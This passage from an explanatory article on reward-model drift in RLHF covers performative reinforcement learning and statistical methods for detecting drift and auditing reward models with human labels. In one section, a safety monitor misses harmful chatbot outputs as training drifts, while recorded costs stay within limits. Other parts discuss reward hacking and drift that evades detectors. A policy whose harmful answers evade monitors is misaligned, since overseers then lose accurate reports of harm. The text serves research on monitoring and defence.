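In reward model training, much of the drift comes from the policy, so B depends on how far the developers' own updates move the outputs, and they can't know it in advance. In the unpenalised runs of Gao and colleagues, the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If that square root is a fair measure of drift in the reward model's inputs, these runs resemble the case where B grows with T and the average error need not vanish.

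Performative reinforcement learning extends performative prediction to policies that change their own rewards and the effects of their actions, so it does not assume that drift comes from outside. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if it is the best one for the environment it creates. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a suitable penalty. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this result to larger problems. As in performative prediction, a stable policy need not be optimal, so *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on finding the optimal one instead.

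Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies which stability guarantees hold without the smoothness assumption. Farina and Perdomo had shown that a random mixture of prediction models can always be made approximately stable. Mandal proves that a mixture of policies can always be made locally stable, meaning that no small change to the policies would earn more reward in the environments they create. But sometimes no mixture is stable against large changes.

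A simplified version of Mandal's example has two junctions in a row. The safe turn at both junctions is left in world A and right in world B. A wrong turn ends the journey, and the environment always responds with the world where the current policy does worse.

- A mixture of policies that turn almost at random can face each world half the time. It gets through about a quarter of the time.
- Turning left at the first junction only gives a success rate of one half in world A and zero in world B, so the average is still a quarter.
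- Turning left at both junctions always works in A and never in B, for an average of one half.

A learner that checks one small change at a time would find nothing to improve, although the mixture is far from stable. The last policy wouldn't help, because the environment would respond by switching to world B.

Mandal also proves that a simple algorithm comes close to full stability if the effects of actions can change only a little. The remaining error is at most γε/(1 − γ)³, where ε limits those changes and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so it rules out very little. Some error is unavoidable with limited data, but Mandal's lower bound on it is only about 0.01 in this example, so the smallest achievable error could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 9.

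Text generation may be an easier case. When a policy adds a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, and retraining doesn't change this. The policy affects only the rewards, through the retrained reward model. So ε is zero, and the theorem guarantees a stable mixture however the reward model responds. But the algorithm would need a separate estimate for every possible piece of text, so developers couldn't run it in its current form. The result also wouldn't cover a chatbot whose users change how they reply.

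### When the scorer reports the cost

All these guarantees concern recorded rewards and costs. Suppose the chatbot is allowed 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and a monitor counts them. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful answers, a count of 20 means there were about 22. If training has changed the outputs so that the monitor catches only 10%, the same count means there were 200. The recorded constraint violation is zero in both cases, and Ding and Lavaei's theorem would hold for the recorded costs.

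A primal-dual method could make this even worse than a fixed penalty would. When the policy's harmful answers start to evade the monitor, the recorded harm falls below the limit, and the method lowers the penalty weight. The policy then receives a smaller penalty even for the harmful answers that the monitor still catches.

SPIN's test has the same weakness if the forecast uses the reward model's score, which keeps rising during overoptimisation. But its design doesn't depend on who causes the drift. Developers can keep a checkpoint that people have approved and replace it only when fresh human comparisons favour the new one. If people prefer the new policy's answers in 55% of comparisons, about 270 comparisons are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it is better on those prompts. This supports a decision about the current policy but doesn't guarantee anything about the policy after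 another thousand updates.

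## How can drift be detected before it does damage?

The most direct method is to collect new human labels on the current policy's outputs and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. About 110 comparisons are enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy, but detecting a two-point fall takes about 2,500. Detectors that use no labels are cheaper, but they react to changes in the outputs, which training causes even when the reward model is still accurate.

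*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the same trade-off for data streams. Detectors that compare old and new inputs can detect a shift before errors increase, and they don't need the labels that error-tracking detectors require, but they raise more false alarms.

### Tracking the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the best-known error-rate detectors, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It works like this:

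1. After each labelled example, DDM updates the model's error rate so far, p, and the standard deviation of that estimate, s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of examples.
2. It records the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts to store examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, DDM declares drift and fits a new model to the examples stored since the warning. If p + s falls back first, the warning counts as a false alarm.

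Suppose a reward model has disagreed with labellers on 20% of 1,000 comparisons, its lowest rate so far. The warning level is then 22.5% and the drift level 23.8%. If the error rate on new comparisons jumps to 30%, the warning level is reached after about 150 of them and the drift level after about 360. If the earlier record covered 10,000 comparisons, reaching the drift level would take about 880 new ones, because the long record dilutes the new errors. Bayram and colleagues describe a variant that regularly discards old examples to limit this dilution.

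*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a drift detector that adjusts how much history it keeps as the data change. ADWIN compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window and drops the older part when the two clearly differ. Its rates of false alarms and missed changes have proven limits.

On one artificial dataset where the right answers suddenly reversed, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. It raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time. But better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector found drift. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, point out that detectors that raise more alarms trigger more retraining, which by itself improves accuracy when recent data are the best guide. On electricity price data that Gama and colleagues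 had also used, DDM raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but repeating the last label seen was right 84.8% of the time.

### Counting uncertain inputs

DDM needs a label for every example, which in RLHF would mean paying people for labels throughout the run. Before they built Predict-Detect, Sethi and Kantardzic developed margin density drift detection (MD3), which uses new labels only after an alarm. They describe it in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017).

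The margin is the region where a classifier's predictions are uncertain. One common rule puts an input in the margin if the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.5. For a reward model, this would cover every pair where the predicted chance of choosing the first output is between 25% and 75%, so the two scores differ by less than about 1.1 points.

1. On labelled training data, MD3 measures the usual share of inputs in the margin, the usual accuracy, and how much each varies between subsets of the data.
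2. For each new input, it sets S to 1 if the input falls in the margin and 0 if not. It then updates a running share: new share = 0.998 × old share + 0.002 × S. With these weights, the latest 500 or so inputs dominate.
3. If the running share moves more than two standard deviations from its usual level, in either direction, people label the next 500 inputs.
4. If accuracy on those inputs is more than two standard deviations below its usual level, MD3 retrains the classifier on them. Otherwise, it counts a false alarm.

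The researchers tested MD3 on four security datasets: two of spam, one of phishing websites and one of network intrusions. They compared it with a detector that reacts to a change in any input feature and with one that tracks accuracy using labels for every input. The accuracy and labelling figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Inputs labelled | Alarms | False alarms |
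|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 72.8% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Change in any feature | 88.3% | 19.5% | 12 | 7 |
| MD3 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy tracking | 91.6% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

MD3 also raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers scrambled only unimportant features in six other datasets, it raised none, while the detector that monitored every feature raised 12.

MD3 misses inputs that the classifier gets wrong with confidence. In one synthetic test where all the features moved at once, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of inputs in the margin changed by five points at most. The researchers consider such changes rare in practice, but training against a reward model can produce something similar because it favours outputs that the reward model confidently overrates. Sethi and Kantardzic later warned that attackers could evade or mislead MD3, and it missed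 most of the simulated attacks in their Predict-Detect experiments.

### What unlabelled data can't show

Suppose a policy's summaries grow from 30 words to 60 and the reward model scores the longer ones higher. Readers might also prefer the longer summaries, or they might find them tiresome. The posts, summaries and scores would be the same either way, so a detector that uses only those data must give the same result. It will either raise a false alarm if readers prefer the longer summaries or miss the problem if they don't.

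If readers change their minds while the policy stays the same, real drift has occurred but nothing in the unlabelled data changes. An error-rate detector can also miss real drift, because the error rate stays the same if labellers reverse their verdicts on 50 pairs that the reward model ranked correctly and 50 that it ranked wrongly. Hinder and colleagues therefore consider a model's error an unreliable guide to drift, although it is a sensible guide to whether the model needs an update.

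The size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful, either. In another synthetic test of MD3, the researchers moved the data in two opposite directions. The distance between old and new inputs was 0.58 both times, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error rate stayed the same after one move and rose by 5 to 10 points after the other.

In RLHF, an alarm triggered by change alone is almost useless because training is meant to change the outputs. Developers already measure this change as KL divergence, which grows in both good and bad runs. Rising reward is equally ambiguous because reward also rises during overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues found that a policy's hidden states differ between normal and overoptimised responses, but they already knew which responses were which.

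Some drift escapes detection because of how detectors group data. Most detectors compare the average contents of two time windows. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that for many common choices of windows, the data can change while those averages stay equal, so the detector misses the change no matter how much data it has. Simulations matched the theory almost perfectly. Combining detectors that use different windows leaves fewer kinds of drift undetected.

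A policy has no particular reason to learn these patterns if the detector doesn't affect its reward, so they matter more where someone wants to hide a change. They can also be useful, as in data from a water network, where a detector with a one-week window ignored the weekly cycle in demand and mainly detected a leak.

### Disagreement among reward models

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that reward models that perform alike on their training data can give very different scores once the policy moves away from it. Disagreement between them could therefore serve as a warning signal that needs no labels. Suppose four reward models score an early summary 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and a late one 5.0, 1.0, 4.0 and 0.5. At least two of them must be badly wrong about the late summary, even if nobody knows which.

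Agreement between reward models is less informative, because they can share an error. If longer answers won nearly all the training comparisons, all four models will overrate length and so agree. The judges in Wong and colleagues' monitor experiments showed signs of shared weaknesses. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* describes an earlier spam filter that retrained when its classifiers disagreed, but also relied on periodic labelled checks in case most of them were wrong together.

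Disagreement has also done poorly as a way to choose which outputs people should label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a negative result with three random seeds, and cites a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. These experiments tested ways to choose outputs for labeling, so they don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for disagreement as a warning during training.

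Developers can also lower the reward for outputs on which the reward models disagree, an approach that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. This should discourage some exploitation, but it probably makes disagreement a weaker warning signal, because training then favours outputs on which the models agree, including those that they all score too highly.

### How many labels an audit needs

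Suppose a reward model agreed with labellers on 80% of comparisons before training. In an audit, people compare n new pairs of the current policy's outputs. The developer wants a false-alarm rate of 5% if accuracy is still 80%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to p. The usual approximation for the number of comparisons is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (0.8 − p)]²

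1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For p = 0.7, the numerator is 0.658 + 0.385 = 1.043. Dividing that by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 109.

| Current accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 |
| 70% | about 110 |
| 75% | about 420 |
| 78% | about 2,500 |

An audit can therefore catch a collapse with few labels, but it needs many to detect a slow decline early. The formula also assumes the 80% is exact. If that figure came from a test on 500 comparisons, its standard error is 1.8 points, nearly as large as the two-point fall in the last row.

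Developers can't tell why a reward model's accuracy has fallen from the fall alone. The model may have met unfamiliar outputs, people's preferences may have changed, or the policy may have improved so much that its outputs are hard to tell apart. Developers can check for changed preferences by having people judge some of the original pairs again. If the new judgments differ from the old ones more often than ordinary inconsistency would explain, preferences have probably drifted. To check whether the policy has improved, people can compare its outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint.

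The same calculation applies to the policy's results. In the search agent run that Verma described, accuracy on held-out questions fell by about seven points between steps 500 and 1,000. If we treat the accuracy at step 500 as exact, a test on about 240 questions at step 1,000 would have had an 80% chance of detecting that fall, about 300 steps before the run visibly broke down.

### Checking more than once

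A long run needs many audits, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 separate audits at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per audit keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a fall to 70% then takes about 230 comparisons per audit instead of 110. The developer must also set the number of audits in advance. Retesting one growing set of labels after every new verdict doesn't solve this, because an ordinary test repeated this way will eventually raise a false alarm.

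*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that a fixed labelling budget can waste labels or run out before the evidence is conclusive. Developers can instead use an anytime-valid test, which keeps the false-alarm rate within a set limit no matter when they check the results or stop testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes such tests based on e-processes, which work like a running bet against the claim that the system is working as it should.

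Suppose the claim is that the reward model is still at least 80% accurate. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time the reward model disagrees with a labeller, the stake is multiplied by 1.5, and each time they agree, by 0.875. At exactly 80% accuracy, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1

so the bet makes no profit on average, and at higher accuracy it loses. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can check after every comparison and raise the alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

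If accuracy is 70% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after an average of about 110 comparisons, roughly as many as the single fixed audit needs. These multipliers would usually miss a fall to 78%, because the stake still tends to shrink at that accuracy. Multipliers of 1.1 and 0.975 would detect that fall after about 2,500 comparisons. A developer can split the stake equally between the two pairs of multipliers, which raises the average wait to detect the fall to 70% to about 135 comparisons.

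Bets placed before the accuracy falls delay detection because they shrink the stake. After 500 comparisons at 80% accuracy, the stake has typically shrunk to a few millionths of its starting value, and a fall to 70% then takes about 570 more comparisons to detect. Starting a new bet with each retrained reward model avoids much of this delay, but the 5% limit then applies to each bet separately.

What a drift test measures matters as much as whether it is valid. *WATCH* (2025) builds on conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. Applied to a policy's outputs, such a test would soon raise an alarm in almost any successful run, because training changes those outputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) instead tests whether a measure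 of harm, such as the error rate, has risen by more than a set tolerance, so harmless changes don't trigger an alarm. This suits RLHF better, although it requires labels.

### Which outputs to label, and who should label them

An audit of the reward model should use outputs from the current policy and give extra weight to those that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that a reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation pushes the policy towards. A simple random sample contains few outputs from those regions.

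Suppose a policy has written 1,000 pairs, and 100 of them contain an output with an unusually high score. People label half of these 100 pairs and one in 18 of the other 900, which makes 50 labels from each group. They find that the reward model was wrong on 20 of the high-scoring pairs and 9 of the others. To estimate the overall error rate, each error counts in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of selection:

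(20 × 2 + 9 × 18) / 1,000 = 20.2%

The reward model is still about 80% accurate overall, but it gets 40% of the high-scoring pairs wrong, and those pairs contain the outputs that training is making more common. A simple random sample of 100 pairs would include only about ten high-scoring ones.

Items for human checking must still be chosen partly at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) allows the probability of a check to depend on anything known beforehand, including automatic judges' verdicts and earlier labels, but not on the label that check would produce. The estimates stay valid no matter when the audit stops.

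Automatic judges can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* cites a 2025 result that correcting a judge's verdicts with human labels at most halves the number of labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A judge can't replace human labels, because it may share the reward model's errors. Labellers shouldn't see the reward model's scores before they decide, because the scores could lead them to repeat those errors.

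The labels used for the audit must also stay out of training. MD3 uses the same labels to confirm drift and to retrain the classifier. That saves money, but a reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has just learned from is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, so the next audit needs new labels. Choosing between checkpoints by their audit results creates a milder version of the problem, because the best-scoring of many checkpoints may have done well partly by luck. A final set of labels not used in the choice can check for this.

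Labels take time to collect, and the policy may go through hundreds of updates before the results arrive. Developers can limit the damage by saving checkpoints and releasing only versions that have passed an audit. If they audit every 500 updates and an audit raises an alarm, they lose the updates between the last good checkpoint and the audit, plus those made during labelling.
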